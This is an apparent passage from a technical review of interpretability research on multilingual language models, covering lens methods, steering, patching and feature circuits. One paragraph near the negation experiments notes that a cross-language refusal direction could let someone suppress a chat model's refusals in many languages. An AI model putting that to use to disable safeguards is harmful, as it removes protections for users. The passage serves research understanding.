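For arithmetic, Wu and colleagues used 1,123 expressions that stop before the last number, such as "8=5+". They compared the numeral "3" with the word "three". In Llama-3, the two had about the same probability until around layer 25, after which the numeral became more likely. The similar probabilities show that the hidden state favours the number three in more than one notation, but they don't pass the anchoring test.

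Wu and colleagues also plotted the hidden states for 100 such expressions in two dimensions. The paths passed through the region of the English number words before ending among the numerals. But they chose the two dimensions to spread out just 20 number tokens, ten English words and ten numerals, and points that look close in the plot can be far apart in the full space.

The code experiments used Llama-2 and MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. After the last comma in an unfinished list such as `[1.0, 2.0,`, the next token might be `3.0`, whereas an English speaker might continue with "and". At 6,923 such commas, "and" was more probable than the real next token in the middle layers, but less probable in the last ones. "And" was also more probable than "or" and "not", so the lens was not just giving high probability to any logical word. However, "and" is much more common than either,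 and a general bias toward common words could explain part of the result.

Wu and colleagues then looked at 540 arguments of function calls. In Python's range(0, 10), for example, 0 is the start and 10 is the end. In the early and middle layers, the hidden state just before the argument was closer to the argument's name ("start"), while in the last layers it was closer to the actual expression ("0"). The model seems to represent the argument's role before its exact expression. But it is hard to say that the role is represented in English, since "start" and "end" are also common names in Python code.

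Anchoring therefore has good support for Chinese text in English-dominant models, and less for numerals and code.

### Is English the internal language?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that models make their main decisions in a space centred on English. They studied longer texts by having four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For each word, they checked whether its English equivalent appeared among the words the lens returned. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". No English equivalents appeared before the grammatical words "du" and "le".

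For Mandarin, the share of words with an English forerunner was 71% in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. The share falls as the number of languages that Schut and colleagues list for each model's training rises, from one for Gemma to 23 for Aya. They also suggest that smaller models rely more on English, but Aya is half the size of Llama and relied on it least. Words spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in Dutch and English, inflate some of the figures for other languages but hardly affect those for Mandarin.

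These results count against literal translation. A model that translated its input into English sentences and processed those would need words like "the" and "and" as well as nouns, but the lens seldom returned the English equivalents of such function words in Llama and Aya. The tie between "three" and "3" doesn't fit literal translation either.

An English-centred space is much harder to distinguish from an abstract one that lies closer to English than to other languages. Schut and colleagues contrast their view with that of Wendler and colleagues, whom they count as supporters of a language-agnostic space. But Wendler and colleagues call their concept space English-biased, and both groups expect English content words in the middle layers. In the toy example, "flower" scores highest even though the hidden state has no English component, so an English readout can't show which kind of space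 a model has. Schut and colleagues also rely on a different kind of evidence, the finding that English steering vectors worked better than those in the target language.

*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) suggests another possibility, that English is a default output language. It added up the lens's probabilities for whole groups of tokens. With Norwegian Nynorsk as the target language, the total for English function words rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. With Russian as the target, the total for Cyrillic characters stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 through layer 23, then rose to 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33. If a model favours English output until it switches to another language, English words in the middle layers reflect a provisional prediction about the output and may have little to do with how the model handles meaning. The plots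 by Wendler and colleagues show a similar pattern, with middle-layer states close to a whole cluster of English tokens and not only to the right one.

This result is compatible with the scarcity of English function words in Llama and Aya because Schut and colleagues looked for the translation of each word, while *Language Defaults Before Content* counted any English function word. A hidden state can favour "the" and "of" even if the model is about to write a noun.

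Shani and Basirat doubt that any language dominates. Instead of using the lens, they compared the hidden states of different languages directly in mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) and BLOOM (1.7 billion), using 100 parallel sentences in each of nine languages. At every layer, they described each language's hidden states as a bell-shaped cloud with its own centre and spread, then calculated the probability that a given hidden state belonged to each cloud. A language's dominance score is the average probability that the hidden states of words from the other languages belong to its cloud.

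In the middle layers most scores were around 0.1, and English scored no higher than French, Spanish or Portuguese. Shani and Basirat take 0.1 to mean that a language dominates only about 10% of the others' tokens, but every language would also score 1/9, or 0.11, if the nine clouds coincided completely. The evenness of the scores is therefore more informative than their low values. Hindi was the exception, at up to 0.20, and Shani and Basirat could not explain why. They also assigned each middle-layer token to its most probable cloud. Between 41% and 93% of a language's tokens went to its own cloud, and fewer than 5% of any other language's tokens went to English. The tokens that most strongly resembled another language were largely punctuation, names, and words with a similar form, such as "decade" and "décennie".

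This is good evidence against a general detour through English in these two models, but both are small and trained on many languages. English makes up about 30% of BLOOM's training text, compared with nearly 90% of Llama-2's. The study also measures whether Arabic text has hidden states like those of English text, not whether those states are close to English output words. In the toy example, the state (10, 0, 30) is nearest to "flower", but the hidden states of English text could still be far from that state.

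More recent models also differ from one another. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the lens to Qwen-3, Swallow and CAT-Thinking while they answered science questions in English. Qwen-3 shifted to English tokens at an earlier layer than the other two. In the last layers, Swallow moved towards English tokens and CAT-Thinking towards non-English ones. The lens couldn't separate Japanese from Chinese because they share many characters.

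A shared space whose points lie closer to English words than to words in other languages explains most of these observations in English-heavy models, and an early default to English output may add to the effect. There is no good evidence that models trained on a balanced mix of languages have an internal language.

### What the logit lens misses

The lens always ranks the same fixed list of tokens, so some token comes first even if the hidden state represents something that no token expresses. A concept that takes several tokens to write can appear only through its first piece or through a related word. This affects languages unequally. If an Estonian word has no token of its own but its English translation does, the lens may be able to return a complete name for the concept only in English.

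The lens is also biased toward certain words. In the sentences with logical formulas, Wu and colleagues checked whether the hidden state before a name was close to the word for its role: "agent", "recipient" or "theme". In Llama-3, "agent" nearly always had the highest probability, whatever the true role. The correct role came first only after they subtracted each word's average probability at each layer, and in Llama-2 they didn't find this pattern at all. The comparison of "write" with 写 doesn't include this correction. If English words score higher than Chinese ones on any input, part of the English lead comes from that bias and not from the particular sentence.

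A deeper problem is that O is trained to read only the final hidden states, so earlier layers need not use the same coordinates. Suppose the middle layers store the concept "flower" in the third coordinate, and a later layer adds the third coordinate to the first. A middle-layer state of (0, 0, 10) then has a dot product of zero with both "flower" and 花, so the lens misses a concept that the model already holds and will use. Because each layer adds to the previous hidden state, the coordinates tend to change gradually, and the lens works better closer to the output. Its near-random results in the first half of Llama-2 may mean that the model has not yet predicted a next word, that it has predicted one but stored it in other coordinates, or that those layers are doing something else.

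### The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns to correct for the change in coordinates between layers. For each layer, it learns a matrix A and a constant vector b so that A · h + b, where h is the layer's hidden state, gives a prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. Training toward the final prediction makes the tuned lens unsuitable for finding an internal language. If a middle-layer state means "flower" and the model always goes on to write 花, training pushes the tuned lens to return 花. Wendler and colleagues chose the plain logit lens for this reason.

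Gurnee, Sofroniew and other researchers at Anthropic developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures what a hidden state does to later predictions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from a small change to the hidden state at position t after layer ℓ. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final hidden states at that position and at later ones. A Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that says how much each final coordinate moves for a small change in each earlier coordinate. The J-lens averages this matrix over positions and over 1,000 text samples:

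J_ℓ = average of ∂h(t′, L) / ∂h(t, ℓ), for all t′ ≥ t

p_J(token) = softmax(O · norm(J_ℓ · h(t, ℓ)))

In the toy example, the later layer adds the third coordinate to the first, so J turns (0, 0, 10) into (10, 0, 10). The dot products with "flower" and 花 are then 8 and 6, and the concept becomes readable. The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix, which leaves the hidden state unchanged. In a real model the derivatives depend on the text, so a single sample would mix what a hidden state generally represents with how that text uses it. Averaging over many texts keeps the effects they have in common. The average also includes effects on later positions, so the J-lens can also pick up words that the model may write later.

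Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering its layers from 0 to 100. To answer one question with "red", the model first had to identify Mars. The J-lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but before layer 58 it returned fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens returned "red" from layer 38 onwards. They then assembled six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, and the J-lens recovered these steps best in all six. It outperformed the logit lens modestly on two sets and substantially on the other four, including the multilingual one. However, they chose steps that a single token could name, which suits every lens of this kind.

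In the first third of the model, no lens gave meaningful results. The tuned lens still predicted the output better than the others there, but Gurnee and colleagues found that nearly all of this advantage came from the constant b, which is the same for every input. A lens can therefore score well on prediction without revealing anything about the hidden state.

In its standard form, the J-lens still reads only single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the part of a hidden state that a few J-lens word vectors (typically up to 25) can reproduce. It accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the hidden states, so most of what they contain cannot be read directly as words. Low token energy in Llama-2 also suggested this.

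One prompt asks in Chinese for the opposite of 小, "small". In the intermediate layers, the J-lens returned "big" and "bigger" alongside the answer, 大. It also returned "Chinese", which suggests that the model represents the concept and the output language separately, as in the toy example. Swapping the English words' coordinates for those of "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长, "long", so these directions affect the output.

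However, the averaging makes it hard to tell how English the concept is. The text samples resemble ordinary training data, and if most of them are in English, a language-agnostic direction for bigness will on average make the model more likely to write "big". The J-lens would then label the direction in English because of the samples. The samples can't be the whole explanation, since the logit lens doesn't use any and also returned "big" or "large" on the same prompt. Computing J from Chinese text alone would test this directly. If the top word changed from "big" to 大, the English label would have come from the samples and not from the hidden state.

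## Changing the shared representation and watching the output

Similarity scores and lens readings are measured without changing the hidden states, so they cannot test the use claim, which is that later layers rely on the shared representation. To test it, researchers change a hidden state partway through the model, let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the output with that of an unchanged run. The two runs are otherwise identical, so the change must have caused any difference in the output.

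Almost any large change to the representation will disturb the output, so the test needs a specific prediction. If the hypothesis is right, a change derived from English should alter the meaning of the output in the same way when the model is working on Spanish or Python, without otherwise garbling it.

### Adding a steering vector

Turner and colleagues described a simple method in *Activation Addition*. The model first processes two contrasting prompts, such as "Good" and "Bad", and the researcher records a hidden state for each at a middle layer. The difference between the two states is the steering vector, v. While the model processes a new text, the researcher adds a multiple of v at the same layer:

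v = h("Good") − h("Bad")

h′ = h + α · v

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α steers towards "Bad". In one example, the model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but steering it towards "love" made it continue with a declaration of love. The method needs no labelled data and no further training.

Subtracting one recorded state from another removes whatever they have in common, including their language. In a simplified example, the first coordinate represents sentiment and the second represents language, with "Good" at (1, 2), "Bad" at (−1, 2), "Bueno" at (1, −2) and "Malo" at (−1, −2). The English and Spanish words form separate clusters, but subtracting "Bad" from "Good" gives the same steering vector as subtracting "Malo" from "Bueno", (2, 0). If the model instead had one sentiment coordinate for English and another for Spanish, the English vector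 might be (2, 0) and the Spanish vector (0, 2). Adding the English vector would then leave the Spanish sentiment coordinate unchanged.

### Sentiment, sums and Python code

Wu and colleagues steered Llama-3 while it continued 1,000 Spanish texts and 1,000 Chinese product reviews. They built the steering vectors from "Good" and "Bad", "Bueno" and "Malo", or 好 and 坏, and added them at the beginning of the text. A separate model then scored the sentiment of each continuation, giving higher scores to more positive text. The table gives averages over ten runs.

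| Text | Steering words | No steering | Towards negative | Towards positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Spanish | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| Spanish | English | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.159 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 0.178 | 0.152 | 0.153 |
| Chinese | English | 0.178 | 0.161 | 0.179 |

The steering experiment is weak evidence for a shared space. Wu and colleagues conclude that steering across languages is consistently successful, and the English vectors moved the score in the intended direction all four times. But they moved it by only 0.001 to 0.017, while the standard deviations across runs were 0.022 to 0.040. If the runs are independent, only one of the eight shifts in the table is more than twice its standard error, and that one comes from steering Spanish text with Spanish words. The Chinese words failed as a benchmark because steering towards 好 ("good") made the text less positive.

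The arithmetic experiment had a much larger effect. After "4=1+", the model would normally write 3. Wu and colleagues took the difference between the hidden states for the English words "two" and "three" and added it to the hidden state at the plus sign. The hidden state at a word mostly reflects what comes next, so they took the state for "three" from the end of a phrase that calls for it, such as "Eight equals to five plus". They counted a success only if the model wrote 2 and then completed the sum correctly, giving "4=1+2+1". At the most effective intervention strength, the model did this in over 90% of 846 sums.

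The switch from 3 to 2 is good evidence that English number words and numerals share a direction. The repair is less informative, because an unedited model given the text "4=1+2" might well continue with "+1" too. The edits also came late, at layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3 and layer 30 of 32 in Llama-2, so the result is better evidence about the late layers than about a hub in the middle layers.

For code, Wu and colleagues used Python's range function, which accepts one or two arguments. For example, range(5) and range(0, 5) both count from 0 to 4. They took 159 one-argument calls and, at layer 17 of Llama-2, added the output embedding of "start" minus that of "end" to the representation at the opening parenthesis. At the most effective intervention strength, the model wrote the two-argument version in 67% of cases. They left out Llama-3 because it usually writes that version anyway.

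Aligned vocabularies explain the code result less easily than the sentiment result, since "start" and 0 are not translations. As with the lens readings, though, "start" and "end" may be Python terms as much as English words. The 90% and 67% figures are somewhat optimistic because each is the best result over a range of edit strengths. Similar edits changed other models' outputs about animal sounds and the colours in images.

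### Copying a concept from one translation into another

Researchers construct steering vectors, whereas activation patching uses a hidden state that the model itself produced. The researcher saves the hidden state at one position and layer while the model processes a source prompt, then uses it to overwrite the corresponding hidden state while the model processes a target prompt. If the output now matches the source prompt in some respect, the copied state must have carried that information.

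In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) patched hidden states between word-translation prompts in Llama-2 7B. Each prompt contained five example translations and then a word to translate. In a typical pair, the task in the source prompt was to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the task in the target prompt was to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. For 200 pairs of prompts, the researchers copied the hidden state at the last position from the source to the target, one layer at a time.

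| Layer of the patch | Answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | lemon, from the target | Chinese, from the target |
| 12–16 | limone | lemon, from the target | Italian, from the source |
| 17–31 | libro | book, from the source | Italian, from the source |

"Limone" was not the correct answer to either prompt. The copied state at layers 12 to 16 evidently encoded Italian as the output language but not yet the concept of a book, so the later layers still got the concept of a lemon from the French word through attention. So at the last position, the model represented the output language a few layers before the concept.

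This result doesn't settle whether the concept itself is language-agnostic, because it fits both hypotheses that Dumas and colleagues set out. Under the first, the model represents the concept independently of language, then expresses it in the output language. Under the second, it represents something like "lemon in French" and uses a translation route specific to French and Chinese. For ten languages, the first hypothesis requires ten output routes, one for each language, while the second requires 90, one for each ordered pair.

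Dumas and colleagues next patched the position of the word to be translated. The concept reaches the last position over several layers, so they overwrote the hidden states at the French word from a given layer onwards. When the patch began at any layer from 0 to 15, the model assigned a high probability to the Chinese word for "book". This result is also consistent with both hypotheses, since the model could convert "book in German" to Chinese.

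To separate the hypotheses, they averaged the hidden states for "book" from five prompts with different languages: German to Italian, Dutch to Finnish, Chinese to Spanish, Spanish to Russian, and Russian to Korean. Suppose that each state is the sum of a concept part, z_C, and a language part, z_i. The average over k prompts is then:

(1/k) · Σ (z_C + z_i) = z_C + (1/k) · Σ z_i

Under the first hypothesis, averaging representations across languages preserves the concept and mixes only the language parts. In the earlier toy example, averaging English dog (1, 0, 2) and Chinese dog (1, 0, −2) gives (1, 0, 0), which still represents a dog. Under the second hypothesis, the average would mix five language-specific concepts, and the translation should get worse.

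Inserting the average at the French word improved the translation, giving the Chinese word for "book" a higher probability than inserting a state from a single prompt did. Averaging over different example translations in the same pair of languages did not produce this improvement, so the variety of languages seems to matter. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote, in which the concept common to the languages remains and the errors specific to each cancel. They found the same improvement in several other models, including Llama-2 70B, Qwen 1.5 7B and the deliberately multilingual Aya 23 8B.

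The translation result is weaker evidence because Chinese was among the five input languages, so one of the averaged states came from a prompt that contained the correct Chinese answer. A further experiment by Dumas and colleagues avoids this problem. They inserted averaged states into prompts that asked for a definition, and used a separate model to measure how close the answers were to dictionary definitions. For definitions in English and French, none of the averaged states came from a prompt that named the concept in that language. The definitions were still about as good as, or better than, those the model wrote when given the word directly. States taken from translation prompts also worked about as well as states taken from definition prompts, so the representation isn't specific to translation.

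This is strong evidence that models use a shared representation for simple words. It counts against the view that concept and language are fully entangled, though each state could still contain much language-specific information too. Dumas and colleagues tested only very simple concepts, and none specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

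### Language and content in whole sentences

A patch can improve an output for reasons unrelated to meaning, such as making the model write in the right language. Shenbin Qian and Yves Scherrer controlled for this in *Language Defaults Before Content*. They collected sentences that a model translated well in one direction but badly in another, such as well from Hindi to English but badly from Kashmiri. They then copied the hidden state at the last position of the successful prompt into the failing prompt.

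In a matched patch, both prompts contained the same sentence in different languages. In a shuffled patch, the copied state came from a successful prompt with a different sentence. If both patches help equally, the copied state contributes something that doesn't depend on the sentence's content, such as the output language.

In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, this happened when only the successful prompt asked for English. Qian and Scherrer scored the outputs with chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference English translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Between layers 15 and 16, the gain from a matched patch jumped from 8.0 to 28.5 points, and the gain from a shuffled patch from 7.8 to 28.5. Which sentence the patch came from made almost no difference, so the copied state was pushing the output towards English in general.

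The patch's content began to matter one layer later, at layer 17. When both prompts asked for the same output language, a matched patch there raised the score by 1.79 points, while a shuffled patch lowered it by 2.35. A state that the model computed from Hindi can therefore slightly improve its translation of the same sentence from Kashmiri, as we would expect if the two languages share a representation.

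Qian and Scherrer found a larger effect on a reading test with four answer options, using questions that the model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. With matched patches, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while shuffled patches never did much better than chance. But the copied state may have contained little more than the letter of the correct option, and a model can transfer "B" between languages without representing the passage's meaning in a shared form.

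Switching the output to a language other than English mostly required a patch at layers 22 to 24, and often failed even then. The best patches switched 44% of outputs from Khmer to Chinese, but only 12% from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. Two other models showed the same order of stages. The table lists the layer at which each kind of information first took effect.

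| Model | Number of layers | Default to English | Content | Specific other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Llama-3.1 the first two stages were less distinct, because the push towards English built up gradually over several layers.

This order differs from the one in Llama-2, where a patch could switch the answer to Italian before the concept had arrived. Dumas and colleagues also mention a study by Fierro and colleagues in which models recalling facts determined the concept before the language. The order seems to depend on the task, the model or the languages involved. In all these studies, language and content can reach the last position at different layers, which would be hard to explain if the two were inseparable.

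### Negation and refusal

Negation is a demanding test of shared meaning because languages mark it so differently. English adds "not", French usually puts "ne" and "pas" around the verb, and Chinese often puts 不 before it. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, tested whether one steering vector could control all of them. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in negation, in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, and averaged the difference between the hidden states over 150 pairs per language:

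d = average of (h(negated sentence) − h(affirmative sentence))

Adding a multiple of d to the hidden states of an affirmative sentence should make the model translate it as a negated one, and subtracting it from those of a negated sentence should do the reverse. Nguyen and colleagues edited the hidden states only for the source sentence, not for the translation as the model wrote it. An output counted as a success only if it had the intended polarity, was in the right language, was not degenerate, and otherwise kept its content. They chose the layer and strength using sentences that were not in the final test, which makes the success rates more trustworthy than if they had picked the best result over many strengths.

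Across six models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the English vector added negation in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and language, and removed it in 77% to 99%. Random vectors typically had a 0% success rate. In Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3.5-9B, the English vector worked at least 88% of the time on French, Vietnamese and Chinese. Some other combinations were much weaker. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the French vector removed negation from only 43% of English sentences.

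The English vector also worked on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which Nguyen and colleagues had not used to build or select it. It succeeded at least 85% of the time in the three models they tested on these languages. The vector could also reverse meanings that the translation expressed without "not". When Qwen3-4B translated a Chinese sentence as "We are unwilling to participate", subtracting the vector changed "are unwilling" to "want". Such reversals succeeded in 68% of 44 cases across the six models, so the vector does more than insert or delete one word.

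The vectors for different languages had cosine similarities between 0.48 and 0.82. The strength of the edits helps explain why they transferred so well. An α of 1 would add the average difference between a negated sentence and an affirmative one, but Nguyen and colleagues used 2, 4 or 6. If two languages have vectors of equal length and a similarity of 0.48, adding four times the first vector moves the hidden state along the second by 4 × 0.48 = 1.92 times that vector's length, nearly twice the usual difference. A high success rate therefore requires only that the vectors have a substantial component in common.

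The same method has a practical use in AI safety. Whether a chat model refuses a harmful request can depend largely on one direction in its hidden states, and Wang and colleagues (2025), cited by Nguyen and colleagues, found a universal refusal direction across languages. If the direction is shared, someone who finds it using only English requests may be able to suppress refusals in other languages too. Sharing can also help defenders. Dumas and colleagues point out that safety training on English data alone carries over to other languages, and suggest that language-agnostic representations would explain this.

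### Swapping "big" for "long"

Steering adds a concept to the hidden state without removing what was already there. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues use the Jacobian lens (J-lens) to make a more precise edit. For two words, they measure how much of the hidden state lies along each word's J-lens vector, swap the two amounts, and leave everything at right angles to both vectors unchanged. If the vectors for "big" and "long" were the first two coordinate axes, a state of (5, 1, 7) would become (1, 5, 7).

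This method turned the Chinese answer 大, "big", into 长, "long", in the previous section's example. The edit involved only English words, but the model still answered in Chinese, so the edit changed the concept without changing the language. This is only one prompt, and some effect on the output is expected, because the lens vectors are defined as the directions that tend to make the model produce particular words.

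Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each concept's vector into a part inside the J-space, which typically held 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then swapped one concept for another by editing one part at a time, with edits of equal size. The new concept reached the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials when they edited the J-space part and in 5% when they edited the remainder. The experiment didn't compare languages, but it shows that a small part of a vector can control an output even when the rest has little effect.

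### Does the model normally work this way?

An edit can change the output through a mechanism that the model doesn't ordinarily use. Suppose the later layers set the sentiment of Spanish output to a + b, where Spanish text determines a, and b is zero unless the text is English. An English steering vector that raises b will make the Spanish output more positive, even though the model doesn't ordinarily use b for Spanish. Removing b during ordinary Spanish runs would reveal this, because the output would stay the same.

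Removing negation comes closer to such a test, since it starts with sentences that are negated. But subtracting two to six times the usual difference does more than erase negation, and may push the state well past that of an ordinary affirmative sentence. Setting the negation component to a neutral value would be a cleaner test of whether the model's output depends on that component.

Swapping the part of each concept outside the J-space had a small effect. To test the route of this effect more directly, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swaps while holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their normal values throughout the model. The effect disappeared, so it must have passed through the J-space. A similar experiment could test the semantic hub hypothesis by changing the meaning of a Chinese input while holding the shared component fixed. If the output still changed correctly, the model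 would have a way to process the meaning without the shared component.

Strong edits can also produce hidden states that never occur in normal use. When Wu and colleagues used Spanish words to steer Spanish text towards negative sentiment, its perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is, rose from 7.35 to 10.54, compared with 8.75 when they used English words. Patching inserts a real hidden state into an unfamiliar context, such as a state from a German-to-Italian prompt among French and Chinese words. Averaged states may also be unusually short, because parts that point in different directions cancel, so Qian and Scherrer rescaled theirs to the usual length.

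A patch at one position can also miss information held elsewhere. In Llama-2, overwriting the French word changed the translation only if the patch began by layer 15, because the last position had collected the concept by then. A researcher who tried only layer 20 would have seen no effect, although the word's hidden state had been essential a few layers earlier. Qian and Scherrer could describe the difference between Norwegian and Swedish hidden states almost completely with a few dozen features, yet copying the whole state at the last position rarely switched the output from Norwegian to Swedish. The model may have been taking the choice of language from positions that the patch did not change.

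## Shared and language-specific parts of the network

Steering and patching change a hidden state directly, so they reveal little about which parts of the network produce it or use it. To find those parts, researchers break the model's activity into smaller components and check which ones respond to a meaning in every language and which respond to only one language.

### Features and circuits

The smallest component is the neuron, one of the many intermediate numbers that each feed-forward network computes from the hidden state before producing its output. Neurons typically respond to several unrelated things. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) mentions one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron that is active in both English and Korean therefore does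 not necessarily represent a concept shared by the two languages.

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that describes hidden states in terms of features, which are directions that each stand for one recognisable property. It writes a hidden state h as:

h = b + Σ f_i · v_i + ε

Here v_i is the direction of feature i, f_i is how active that feature is, b is a constant and ε is the remainder. Training keeps ε small while leaving most of the f_i at zero. In the earlier toy example, the vector for dog was (1, 0, 2) in English and (1, 0, −2) in Chinese. An autoencoder could describe the English vector as one unit of "dog", (1, 0, 0), plus two units of "English", (0, 0, 1). It could describe the Chinese vector as one unit of the same "dog" feature plus two units of "Chinese", (0, 0, −1).

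The method misses anything that stays in ε, and it can struggle with concepts that a model stores along a curve or circle instead of a straight direction. It also describes one layer without explaining how the model computed it. For that, researchers use a transcoder, which imitates a feed-forward network by predicting its output from its input through a small number of active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features at layer k can contribute to the feed-forward output m at layer k and at every later layer:

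z_k = ReLU(W_k · h_k + b_k)

m_ℓ ≈ Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} · z_k + c_ℓ

The transcoder multiplies the hidden state by the matrix W_k and applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, to get the features' activity z_k. The matrices D convert this activity into the features' contributions to later layers. Researchers replace the model's feed-forward networks with the transcoder and calculate how much each feature affects each later feature on a given prompt, which produces an attribution graph. They then remove the weak connections, and the remaining graph is their best guess at the circuit.

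The graph treats the model's attention patterns as fixed, so it cannot show why the model attended to one word rather than another. It also describes the substitute model rather than the original, so researchers change the same features in the original and check whether the output changes as predicted. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter.

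### One antonym circuit in three languages

One example is how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, completes "The opposite of 'small' is" and its French and Chinese translations. At the word "small", features in early layers represent the word's connection with size. At the prompt's last position, features in the middle layers represent the request for an antonym, and these activate features for largeness. Meanwhile, features from the first few layers track the prompt's language, partly from the opening quotation mark. The language and largeness features together produce "large" or its French or Chinese equivalent.

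Lindsey and colleagues changed each part separately. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the right language. When they replaced the size features with the temperature features of the English word "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language. Replacing the early language features changed only the language of the answer. The synonym edit required six times the features' normal activity, but it began to work at about four times in all three languages, as one would expect if the languages share a mechanism.

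The circuits differ across the three languages. Of 27 features in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to stay in all three graphs after pruning. The step from "antonym" to "large" also seems to work by changing where the model attends, which the method cannot trace. English has a privileged position because the shared largeness features act more directly on English output words, while French and Chinese words depend more on additional features for expressing a particular concept in a particular language. This fits the default to English that Qian and Scherrer found by patching.

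For a broader measure, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics with French and Chinese translations and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. At each layer, they calculated:

overlap = (features active in both versions) / (features active in either version)

If two translations of a paragraph each activate 100 features and share 50 of them, the overlap is 50/150, or one third. Translations overlapped much more than unrelated paragraphs in the middle of the model, but only slightly more at the beginning and end. Overlap was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs that do not share an alphabet. Lindsey and colleagues infer that the shared fraction grows with model size, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

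### Small models and grammar

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese and found a similar pattern (*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*). They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread across the five languages. In 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again at the end, whether English made up 90% or 20% of the training text. A model trained without any English showed the same rise and fall, with its peak at layers 5 and 6. A 4-layer model did not show this pattern, so it may require a certain depth.

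They also saw it in Llama 3.2 1B, the model in which Martins and Dunn could recover a sentence's language at every layer. Harrasse and colleagues found a small number of late features that are active on 50% to 100% of a language's tokens and draw on early features and the tokens themselves. Information about the language can therefore pass through the middle layers while most of the features there represent other things, which makes the two results easier to reconcile. Replacing one language's late features with another's made words of the new language much more likely, though a fully correct answer usually took further changes.

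Brinkmann and colleagues looked for grammatical features shared across languages in Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, a model designed for 23 languages. For each language and each grammatical property, such as plural number or past tense, they trained a classifier on hidden states from layer 16. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find the 32 features with the most influence on each classifier. Classifiers for the same property in different languages shared up to half of these features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

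Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages lowered the performance of the Llama-3 classifiers to 61% on average, which is close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%, so a few very general features accounted for most of the drop. Brinkmann and colleagues trained the autoencoder mainly on English text, so it had little opportunity to learn features that occur only in another language, such as Turkish. This could make grammar look more shared than it is. They did confirm that the autoencoder reconstructs hidden states from other languages well.

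To test whether the model also uses such features when it writes, Brinkmann and colleagues changed a single feature while Llama-3 translated among English, French, German and Turkish. The edit often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and rarely affected the other properties. For some properties, changing one feature was not enough. The edits also generally had to raise the feature's activity well above its normal range, which sometimes produced nonsense.

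Languages also differ in grammar, so some parts of the network should be language-specific. For example, English changes the verb to mark the past tense, while Chinese does not. In *The Same but Different* (2024), Zhang, Yu and colleagues traced the circuits for two tasks in English and Chinese, using both multilingual and monolingual models. They found evidence that models use the same circuit where the two languages share a grammatical process, and extra components where one language requires a process the other lacks.

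### Neurons that prefer one language

The best-known evidence for separate parts is older. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, measured how often each neuron in Llama-2, BLOOM and other models was active on Wikipedia text in up to seven languages. For each neuron, they rescaled these rates to add up to one, giving p_k for language k, and calculated the entropy:

LAPE = −Σ p_k · log p_k

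LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy. A neuron equally active in seven languages scores 1.95 (using natural logarithms). One active on 60% of French tokens and 2% of tokens in each of the other six languages scores 0.75. Tang and colleagues labelled the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores language-specific, leaving out those that were rarely active in any language.

In the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, this gave about 23,000 neurons. The second layer had about 7,000 of them, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four of the 80 layers had over 1,000 each. English had 836, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages.

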